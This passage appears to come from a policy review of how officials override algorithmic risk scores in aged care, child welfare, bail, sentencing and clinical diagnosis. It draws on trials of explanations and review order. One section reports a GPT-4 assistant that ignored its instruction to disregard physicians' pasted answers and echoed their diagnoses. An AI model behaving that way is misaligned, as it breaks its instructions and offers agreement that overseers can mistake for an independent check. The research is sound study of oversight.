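The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so the report supports the claim that assessors lack a way to correct mistakes, but not that the algorithm makes many. It does weaken the department's defence of its evidence, because the Ombudsman pointed out that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

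The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department only "noted" this and pointed to a narrower plan. According to CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026), that plan would let a delegate refer a complex case to the department when the result does not reflect the person's needs. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the tool sets funding and priority, due in the first half of that year.

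A referral would give delegates a way to object, but somebody else would make the decision. How much it helps will depend on which cases count as exceptional, how long a referral takes, and whether the department can approve a level that the algorithm did not produce. As Liao describes the plan, staff could change the inputs, but the algorithm would still determine the funding. If that remains true, a referral would only be a more complicated way to correct the form. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the plan "a sensible approach" but wanted more detail, including on how people could appeal.

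The department could also struggle to keep up with referrals. If delegates referred 1% of 200,000 assessments a year, it would receive 2,000 cases. It finalised 606 review requests in the first seven months of the new system, a rate of about 1,000 a year. Unless it hired more reviewers, the queue would grow by about 1,000 cases a year, and delegates who knew this might refer only the most extreme ones. According to ANAO, about 113,150 older people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days. A delegate who is sure that the level is wrong would have to decide whether a frail client is better off waiting for a higher level or starting with too little care now.

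## When officials depart from the score, and whether they are right to

Australia's aged-care department forbade overrides because it thought assessors' judgments varied too much, and senators voted to restore overrides so that assessors could correct mistakes. Which side has the better case depends on what officials do when they disagree with an output and how often they are right. Most of the field evidence comes from child welfare agencies and criminal courts.

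### How caseworkers talk about a score

When Douglas County, Colorado, introduced a risk score for reports of child abuse and neglect, it randomly chose which teams of caseworkers could see the score and filmed some of their meetings. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of 41 meetings, which covered 207 reports.

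The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether the county would remove the child from home within two years. Children with scores below 9 had less than a 5% chance of removal, and those with a score of 20 had a 35% chance. Teams discussed each report before looking at the score, and then decided whether to investigate.

The researchers never saw workers question a score that matched what the team already thought. Scores in the middle of the range frustrated the workers, who had to decide whether to investigate. One called a 12 "a very neutral number" and another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed the chance of removal at each score, so a team could have set a percentage above which it would investigate, but nobody discussed doing this.

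The workers talked most about scores they disagreed with, usually to explain why the score was wrong. They argued that the model gave too much weight to a family's history or to facts such as a parent's drinking, or that it lacked context. One team decided not to investigate a family with a score of 19 because the county had already looked into the earlier concerns.

Some of these explanations were sound, since the model did not use the new report at all. Others were guesses, because staff who don't know the reasons for a score can always suppose that they are bad. Workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, for example, but the model did not use them. The county had given everyone three hours of training that covered the model's data, yet some workers admitted they had not read the materials or did not know which records the model used.

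Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team had planned to take no action but then decided that someone should look into the allegations.

Reports with higher scores were not more likely to be investigated. Each extra point changed the log-odds of an investigation by −0.02, with a standard error of 0.04. The sample was small, so a ten-point difference could still have raised the odds by up to about 80%. The result is odd even if the workers ignored the score, because a competent team should often reach the same conclusion as a useful score without consulting it. One explanation is that the score predicted whether a family would lose a child within two years, while the workers judged whether the latest report was worth investigating. A family may be at high risk even if that report contains nothing to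 investigate.

The workers knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new. They may have behaved differently after the recording stopped and they were used to the score.

### Where scores have had more influence

The full Douglas County trial, which Eiermann and colleagues also describe, found a small effect in the same direction as the two changed decisions. Caseworkers with access to the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases but treated low-risk cases much as before.

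*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, in which some supervisors received a risk score with the usual case records. The score made children with the highest predicted risk more likely to enter foster care or receive services, but changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, so supervisors can respond mainly to extreme scores and still use them to good effect.

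The average effect across many agencies is smaller. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann 2024) compared 121 counties in eight states and found that adopting risk-scoring tools reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by around 1%. The reductions were concentrated among Hispanic and Black children and children at relatively low risk.

Virginia's judges responded to risk scores when sentencing people for felonies, but they departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, such as the leniency towards young defendants mentioned earlier. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Yet judges had been explicitly told that the tool was supposed to reduce the prison population, according to a summary of a talk by Stevenson from HDSI (2021),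 a data science initiative at Harvard. The 2019 version of the paper also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. By contrast, the radiologists who worked with a blood clot detector rejected fewer of its findings in their second year, so experience does not always make people rely on a model more.

In the randomised bail trial in Dane County, the judge also departed from the tool often. Its recommendations had some influence, but the judge set a signature bond in about 48% of the cases where the tool's recommendation was shown and was for cash bail.

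### Following advice when it fits a stereotype

Officials may also follow a score more readily for some groups of people than for others. Selective adherence means following advice when it fits a stereotype and discounting it when it doesn't.

Suppose a school authority's model wrongly predicts poor performance for ten teachers from each of two ethnic groups. If managers correct six of the errors in one group but only three in the other, four teachers in the first group and seven in the second still suffer from a wrong prediction. The managers created this difference by deciding when to trust the model.

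Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for selective adherence in their Dutch experiments on renewing teachers' contracts. In one of them, participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. It made no significant difference whether they thought the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Selective adherence therefore doesn't seem specific to algorithms, but it means that decisions may be biased even when the score is neutral.

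The same pattern did not appear in the experiment with civil servants, perhaps because the recent childcare benefits scandal had made them unusually alert to discrimination.

### Estimating what detained people would have done

Frequent departures from the score could make bail decisions better or worse. To find out which, researchers need to know how defendants behave after release, but nobody can observe this for defendants the judge detains.

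Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020, involving 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm there scored each defendant and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, much like the judge in Dane County.

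Judges received the algorithm's inputs along with its scores, and their training had covered how the scoring worked, so the algorithm was not much of a black box. Any bad overrides are therefore unlikely to be due to a lack of explanation for the scores.

A judge might override the algorithm because they want to detain fewer people, rather than because they misjudge who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 (15%) miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest scores. If the judge released 72 of those, we know how the 72 behaved, but not how the other 8 would have, because they stayed in jail.

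Other judges' decisions can help fill this gap. The city assigned judges to shifts without regard to the defendants, so people who came before different judges at a similar time were alike on average. Suppose judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see misconduct among 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it among 13%. Extending this trend in a straight line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimated misconduct rate of 14% if every low-scoring defendant went free. The judge in the example, at 15%, would have done slightly worse than the algorithm.

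The researchers repeated this calculation for score cutoffs that matched the judges' actual release rates. The method depends on extending the line correctly, though usually only a short distance, because many judges released nearly all low-scoring defendants. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible behaviour among the remaining defendants, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the algorithm. If they had not used the random assignment, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

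### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

In the main analysis, following the algorithm at the same release rate would have reduced misconduct among the people released for about 90% of judges and increased it for the other 10%. Averaged over all cases, the judges' departures raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15% of the usual level. Angelova and colleagues report the same split between judges in the published version of the paper.

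They also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have done by choosing at random whom to release. This result is much less certain. Judges released 83% of defendants, 15.9% of whom went on to commit misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if everyone had gone free. For both figures to be right, the misconduct rate among detained defendants would have to be about

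(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) ÷ 0.17 ≈ 9%

This would mean that judges had, on average, detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of 1 percentage point, and because detained defendants are a small share of the total, a small error in the 14.7% produces a large error in the 9%. The true rate for detained defendants could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20%, and at 20% the judges would have detained riskier people than they released. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is better supported than the finding that most did worse than chance.

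The study compares the performance of judges who saw the algorithm's advice with that of the algorithm alone. It doesn't measure how the same judges would have performed without the advice, so it can't show that the algorithm made their decisions worse.

### What the better judges did differently

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar scores and for defendants who looked alike in the data the algorithm used. The two groups also did not differ clearly in political affiliation or years of experience, but former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group.

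The better and weaker judges seem to have differed mainly in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and colleagues built a second model for each group to predict its release decisions from only the original algorithm's inputs. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they used must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, which suggests that their extra information, or how they used it, mostly added noise.

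For example, weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little, and too little to aggravating factors that court staff had noted, which predicted more. They also reacted to unrelated cases. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 percentage points. The better judges' release rate did not fall after such cases.

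In a survey, weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when deciding whether to require money for bail, while better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could pay. These answers fit the court records, which show that the better judges more often ordered treatment or counselling and less often required money.

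The differences between judges persisted, so they were not just luck. If one judge's estimated misconduct rate, relative to the algorithm, was 1 point worse than another's in early cases, it tended to be about 0.7 points worse in later ones. A court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm generally could not identify them reliably, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise even with more than three years of data. Override rates would not help, because the better and worse judges had similar ones.

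### When a software fault produced wrong scores

Researchers found much better results for Allegheny County's call screeners than for these judges. After the county introduced its family screening tool in August 2016, a software fault gave the model some incorrect inputs, often zeros. Screeners therefore sometimes saw scores that were too low or too high. The county later recalculated the scores, so researchers could compare the scores screeners saw with the correct ones.

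*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used this fault to study whether screeners followed wrong scores. Among children with displayed scores from 11 to 15, screeners sent almost 60% of those whose scores should have been higher for investigation, but only about 30% of the rest. Investigators' later decisions supported these choices. They opened a case for more than half of the children they visited whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others they visited in that range.

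Screeners were worse at noticing scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as correctly scored ones. At the top, where a supervisor had to approve any decision not to investigate, they sent 66% of all flagged children for investigation and 57% of those the tool had flagged by mistake.

An earlier study that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe found the opposite asymmetry among judges in Maryland. The judges tended to follow a recommended sentence for a violent offence when human error had made it too low, but to discount recommendations that were too high.

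The Allegheny screeners may not have realised that any score was wrong. Someone who never looked at the scores would also investigate more of the children whose scores were too low, because those children were at higher risk. But the screeners didn't ignore the tool entirely. After it arrived, the share of cases they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among those whose correct score would have triggered the flag, while the overall share stayed at about 45%. They probably gave the score some weight and kept using what else they knew.

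Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) reached a similar conclusion in a fuller analysis. They found a slight tendency towards automation bias when screeners needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate, but screeners overrode misleading recommendations in most cases.

The screeners had several advantages. They had heard or read the caller's account, which the tool never used, and could look up the correct county records themselves. They had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that newer staff, who have always worked with a score, might not do as well. The tool didn't explain its scores. The researchers could imagine a list of inputs revealing the false zeros, but they could also imagine it persuading screeners that they didn't need to check the records.

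### The racial gap in Allegheny County

Another study of the same county is often quoted as showing that screeners narrowed a racial gap from 20 percentage points to 9. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared screeners' real decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whom the tool rated high risk. The county then sent them corrected data, and they repeated the analysis. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) give both sets of results in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The corrected figures are:

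| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The gap in investigation rates between Black and white children would have been more than twice as large under the tool alone as under the screeners. This is partly because the tool alone would have led to investigations of far more children, which leaves room for a larger gap. But the ratio between the two rates would also have been higher, with Black children 1.36 times as likely as white children to be investigated under the tool alone, compared with 1.16 times under the screeners.

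The first two rows show that the gap hardly changed when the county introduced the tool. "Narrowed" therefore means that screeners' decisions had a smaller gap than the tool's, not that the county became fairer than before. Fogliato and colleagues likewise found that the tool neither reduced nor increased disparities, and that screeners did not override it more for one racial group than another.

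A smaller gap doesn't prove that the screeners' decisions were better. Ignoring the tool's higher scores for Black children could have left some children unprotected if those scores reflected real differences in danger. But if the scores reflected families' greater past contact with public agencies, following them would have sent investigators to families that did not need investigating. In the original data, the tool alone was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the screeners, but in the corrected data it was 2 points less accurate, and the researchers no longer conclude that either was more accurate.

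Randomised trials elsewhere give more direct evidence, because they compare families whose workers could see a score with similar families whose workers could not. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in Northampton County. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), an experiment with 4,681 reported families, found that giving workers access to a tool reduced the racial gap in investigations of children with low scores. So a score can help reduce disparities when workers keep their discretion, even if following it automatically would increase them.

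Only about a third of the bail judges that Angelova and colleagues studied had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm, comparing defendants who would have behaved the same way after release. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so accuracy and fairness did not generally conflict in the city they studied.

### Lenient defaults and Black defendants

Kentucky provides a clearer example of uneven overrides. In a 2019 working paper that De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, Alex Albright found that the racial gap in incarceration widened after the state began using risk assessments. Among low- and moderate-risk defendants, judges overrode the lenient default more often for Black defendants. Judges in whiter counties also followed the default more often. Albright later found that the same recommendations had made lenient bail more common overall.

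Differences between counties can create a gap even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, and its judges follow the lenient default 60% of the time. Another has 500 of each, and its judges follow it 40% of the time. Across both counties, about 53% of white defendants get lenient bail but only 43% of Black defendants do. To close this gap, the state would need to bring the counties' practices closer together. Training the judges to treat defendants equally would not close it, because they already do.

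The differences within counties are more troubling. The judges were less willing to accept favourable advice about Black defendants, which fits selective adherence. Defendants in the same risk category can differ in ways a judge hears about over the phone, such as the details of the alleged offence, so the pattern alone doesn't establish bias. But the judges received the same advice for people in the same category, and their departures from it made racial inequality worse.

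### When private information makes an override worthwhile

In a yes-or-no decision, if the official and the output disagree, exactly one of them is right. Overrides therefore improve accuracy if the official is right in more than half of the disagreements, however accurate the model is overall. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 reports correctly and an official overrides it 50 times. If 30 of the overrides are right, the number of correct decisions rises to 910, and if 20 are right, it falls to 890.

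How often an official must be right to justify departing from the score depends on whether one mistake is worse than the other, as does the cutoff for a "high risk" label. If failing to investigate a child in danger is four times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, an official who investigates despite a low score needs to be right more than 20% of the time, while one who declines to despite a high score needs to be right more than 80% of the time. On these assumptions, Allegheny's screeners were better at the more valuable kind of correction, since they mostly caught scores that were too low.

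To meet either threshold, an official needs information that predicts the outcome, that the score doesn't already reflect, and that the official can weigh sensibly. A caller's description of a fresh injury could qualify in Allegheny County, because the tool used only administrative records. The bail judges also knew something the score didn't reflect, whether a defendant had an out-of-state address, but it predicted little, and acting on it made their decisions worse.

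The judges also had less chance to learn anything useful. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video, and the prosecutor almost never attended. Longer hearings might have given the judges better information, although the weaker judges might have misused that too.

Whether a screener can catch an error also depends on its type. A screener who can see a family's real history doesn't need to predict the future to notice that a low score makes no sense. A mistaken forecast is much harder to spot when all the inputs are correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that people can easily tell when software has labelled a dog as a cat, but are less reliable at judging which defendants will return to court. The screeners' success with faulty inputs therefore doesn't show that they could improve on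 the model's predictions when the inputs are correct.

### What accuracy on one outcome leaves out

The bail study could judge decisions by misconduct because judges in that city could legally consider only the risk of misconduct. Judges might still have cared more about violence than about missed court dates, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society. They found that 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before.

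The same test would be unfair to judges in Virginia. Sentencing law allows a judge to consider more than the risk of reoffending, and Stevenson and Doleac think the judges' systematic departures suggest other objectives. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence despite a high score may agree that the risk is high but think that youth makes the offender less blameworthy. Better predictions would not show that this judge is mistaken.

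Child welfare workers also have aims that their tools don't predict. Stapleton and colleagues compare testing workers on the outcome the tool predicts to scoring players at "a game they are not actually playing". Douglas County's teams declined to investigate four reports because the families were already working with social workers or a parent had already been referred to a substance abuse counsellor. If one of those children later entered foster care, a test of predictive accuracy would count the team's decision as an error, even though a second investigation might have added nothing to the help the family was already getting.

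The outcome can also depend on the decision. Investigators are more likely to find grounds for removing a child from a family they visit than from one they never meet. If a high score leads to a visit and the visit leads to a removal, the score will look accurate, even if the child would have stayed safely at home without the visit.

Comparing judges and an algorithm at the same release rate also does not show whether that rate is right. Angelova and colleagues estimate that using the algorithm to choose whom to release, without changing how many, would prevent about 300 offences a year and save about $2.8 million. They also estimate that releasing everyone would free about 1,950 more people a year and add about $58 million in earnings and government benefits, without raising the misconduct rate above its current level. The second estimate relies on the uncertain figure for how detained defendants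 would have behaved. If that estimate is even roughly right, the city would gain far more by changing how many people it detains than by using the algorithm to choose which ones.

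## Whether explanations or a different order of review restore independent judgment

Explaining a model's output may do less than expected to help reviewers tell when it is wrong. The bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study had learned how the algorithm worked, and most of them still did worse than it did. An agency could instead change when reviewers see an output, how it is worded, or whether they see it at all.

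### What an explanation has to do

An explanation can restore independent judgment only if it helps the reviewer notice when the output is wrong for the case at hand. Suppose the screen gives "three missed appointments" as the reason for a probationer's score of 8. A caseworker who knows that the probationer was in hospital on those dates can see a problem with the score. But if the caseworker knows nothing about the appointments, the explanation only makes the 8 more convincing, whether or not it is right.

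A persuasive explanation can look like a success in a study that measures only average accuracy. Take 100 yes-or-no cases in which the caseworker's first view differs from the model's output, and suppose the output is right in 80 of them:

| | Right outputs followed | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation: caseworker follows 60% of outputs | 48 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 56 |
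| Persuasive explanation: caseworker follows 80% of outputs | 64 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 68 |
| Revealing explanation: caseworker follows 60% of right outputs and 20% of wrong ones | 48 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 64 |

The persuasive explanation leads to the highest number of correct decisions, but the caseworker catches half as many of the model's mistakes as before. The office would make even more correct decisions, 80 in total, if it removed the caseworker.

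A study has to include wrong outputs to show whether an explanation helps people catch them. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explained advice, but the researchers tested only correct advice. Their result doesn't show whether the explanations helped people judge the advice or only persuaded them to accept it.

### Heat maps on chest X-rays

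*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations with both good and bad predictions. It asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. The clinicians first saw two cases without AI and were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw six cases with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the model.

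| Change in accuracy from 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps added about 2 points in both cases. If they had helped clinicians recognise bad predictions, they should have made much more difference with the biased model. The 95% interval for their effect with that model runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so they may have undone nearly two thirds of the harm or made it slightly worse, but they almost certainly didn't undo all of it.

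One biased model predicted pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older, and its heat maps gave a clue to this bias by highlighting signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. To use the clue, they had to understand what the colours meant, realise that bone density is little evidence of pneumonia, and discount the prediction. A heat map highlighting the lungs would have helped even less, because a model can use the right part of an image and still make the wrong prediction.

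Heat maps may add little even when the AI is useful. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The increase from adding the heat map was too small to distinguish from chance.

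### Fluent reasons from language models

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to understand than a heat map and may also be more persuasive. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which such explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors. Bokov and colleagues also warn that a model's written reasoning can justify an answer without mentioning the information the model based it on. A physician who finds nothing wrong with the reasoning might therefore wrongly conclude that the answer is sound.

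Newer models are more accurate, but their supporting material may still mislead. Citations may have misled physicians in the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, but every physician saw them, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better with the answer alone.

Reasons are most useful when they include a claim the reviewer can check. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, describes a physician who noticed that the AI had said a patient had a fever when the patient's temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. The physician pointed this out, and the AI accepted the correction. If the AI had given only a list of diagnoses, the physician would not have seen the mistake.

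An explanation may also lead people to reconsider their own answer. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, found that when a reader and the AI were both wrong, seeing the AI's explanation moved the reader towards the right answer. This is encouraging, but the finding doesn't cover reviewers who start with the right answer and need the explanation to show them why the AI's answer is wrong.

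General information about an algorithm seems less likely to help. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, reports an experiment in which people kept following poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### A disclosed bias that reviewers did not correct

Reviewers may leave an output uncorrected even when they can see what is wrong with it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that made an AI's discrimination explicit.

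The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained two kinds of AI to predict who would do well. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and the "fair" AI left them out.

In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI, and the others had one of two versions. The researchers told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed each applicant's grade on every characteristic, so a professional could see a man gain marks for being male.

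The professionals followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women over men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, but with the generic one they favoured men instead. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

The professionals chose the applicant the AI favored only about 55% of the time, even when it graded that applicant two steps above the other. They probably discriminated less than the generic AI would have alone, but its small influence was enough to reverse the direction of their gender bias.

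The professionals may have understood the warning and decided to accept the discrimination. The researchers paid them according to how well their chosen applicants performed. In development, the generic hiring model was right 91% of the time and the fair one 85%. Most professionals would have earned more by always following either AI. In follow-up interviews, 13 volunteers generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

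A clearer explanation would not change those priorities. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recommend telling staff when to override an AI, giving them data on their own performance and biases, and monitoring the final decisions for discrimination. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) similarly calls for an oversight system that doesn't depend only on individual reviewers.

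### Recording a judgment before seeing the output

If a caseworker records a rating of 5 before seeing the model's 8, the 8 can't influence that first rating. The caseworker may still change it to 7 afterwards, but will have to notice the disagreement first. The agency also gets a record of what the caseworker thought before seeing the model's output.

Everett and colleagues compared the two orders in a trial of 70 physicians, each of whom had an hour to work through up to six written cases. In one group, physicians gave their own diagnoses and next steps, then saw an analysis from a customised version of GPT-4 and could revise their answers. In the other, physicians saw the AI's analysis first. In both groups, the AI could also compare the physician's opinion with its own.

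| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians before seeing the AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, after revision | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 3.0 points higher than those who saw it later, but the 95% interval ran from −1.7 to 7.6, so the difference could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the test closest to a real decision, they scored 8.9 points higher.

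This is weak evidence about independent judgment. The AI scored higher than either group of physicians, so a review order that made physicians defer to it more would probably have raised their scores, just as the persuasive explanation did in the probation example. The scores don't show which group was better at catching the AI's mistakes. Among physicians who answered first, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's output and fell in 12.

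The trial also found an unexpected drawback to having the physician answer first. Physicians in that group pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and these seem to have influenced the AI's output, even though it had instructions to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, but only 3% of the time when the AI did. A physician could easily mistake such agreement for an independent second opinion.

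A hospital could keep the physician's answers from influencing the AI's analysis by having the AI finish before it receives them. An ordinary risk score doesn't have this problem, because the model never receives the reviewer's opinion.

Recording a judgment first also takes time. Physicians who did so averaged 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the others, although this difference could be due to chance. For the benefits caseworker with 40 claims a day, an extra minute on each claim would leave time for one override instead of four.

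Judging a case before seeing the model's output doesn't guarantee that reviewers will use the output well. The physicians in the dermatology experiment all answered before seeing the AI's answer, yet some gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong. Douglas County's child welfare teams also discussed each report before looking at its score, and they hardly ever changed their minds. Judging first may keep reviewers from following a wrong score, but it can also lead them to dismiss a good one.

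### What one radiology department did with unexplained outputs

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina studied how radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital responded when an AI tool's result differed from their initial judgment. The departments used the tools for diagnosing breast cancer, diagnosing lung cancer and estimating a child's bone age. The tools gave no reasons for their results, and the frequent differences left the radiologists more uncertain.

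Only the radiologists who diagnosed lung cancer regularly used the AI's results in their final decisions. They had developed what the researchers call "AI interrogation practices", ways of relating the tool's conclusion to their own. When the two differed, they investigated the difference. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and generally left the AI's results out of their decisions.

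The lung department therefore used the AI without learning how it reached its results. But radiologists can re-examine a scan to see what a tool might have detected. A caseworker given a reoffending score can examine only the person's file and circumstances, which don't show whether that person will reoffend. The departments also had different tools and tasks, so their habits may not fully explain why only one used AI regularly. The study covered how radiologists worked but did not measure whether the lung department's approach made its diagnoses more accurate.

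### Prompts that ask the reviewer to think again

An agency can try to encourage this kind of investigation by interrupting reviewers when they disagree with the output. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu tested messages about responsibility with 96 physicians in late 2025 and early 2026. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2, and could then revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed.

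A control group saw no special message about responsibility. The other three groups read different statements about how physicians and AI developers shared it, followed by reminders during the cases:

| Message | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
| "Dynamic" responsibility, with cues tied to disagreements | 71.7% |

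The dynamic version raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (95% interval 4.3 to 20.7). The full version made no clear difference, so reminding physicians of their responsibility may not be enough alone. The equal version may have lowered accuracy, perhaps because physicians felt that someone else would share the blame.

It is less clear that the dynamic messages made physicians more independent. The cases came from a medical licensing exam, and if GPT-5.2 was right about most of them, physicians could have improved by accepting its advice more often. Each group also had only 24 physicians.

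The reported gap between confidence and accuracy was 15 points in the control group and 4 in the dynamic group. If the gap were measured case by case, 4 points would mean that physicians had almost no confidence in their wrong answers, because 28% of diagnoses were wrong. The figure probably compares average confidence with average accuracy, which wouldn't show that physicians knew which diagnoses were wrong.

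Prompts can also direct attention to the AI's reliability. Accuracy cues of this kind helped trained physicians in the 2026 trial mentioned earlier. Both experiments were short, and staff who see a prompt dozens of times a day may learn to click past it.

### Describing a risk instead of naming an action

An agency could also remove the recommendation and show reviewers only the prediction behind it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Participants read summaries of calls about men in a mental health crisis and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might become violent.

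The researchers randomly varied the race and religion in the summaries. They also built a biased AI that was more likely to suggest calling the police for Black or Muslim men. Some participants read "our model thinks you should call for police help", and others read "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence". The instructions already linked a risk of violence to calling the police, so the two messages gave participants almost the same information.

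The table shows how race and religion changed the odds that clinicians would call the police. A figure of 1 means no difference.

| | No AI | Biased AI names an action | Biased AI flags a risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black compared with white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Muslim compared with religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |

Clinicians showed no clear bias without AI or with the biased flags, but the biased recommendations made them more likely to call the police for Black or Muslim men. The other participants showed the same pattern. A rough comparison of the published margins of error suggests that the advantage of flags is fairly clear for Muslim men but could be due to chance for Black men.

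Flags worked largely because they influenced people less, which also weakened the effect of good advice. When an unbiased AI recommended calling the police, clinicians' odds of doing so rose by a factor of 2.7. When it only flagged a risk of violence, they rose by a factor of 1.6. Participants without clinical expertise hardly responded to flags. An agency with an accurate model would lose some of the model's benefit by switching from recommendations to flags.

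The clinicians responded to unbiased flags but not to biased ones, so they may have been using some judgment. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased AI flagged so many calls that clinicians found it unreasonable. A biased AI that flagged fewer calls might have influenced them more.

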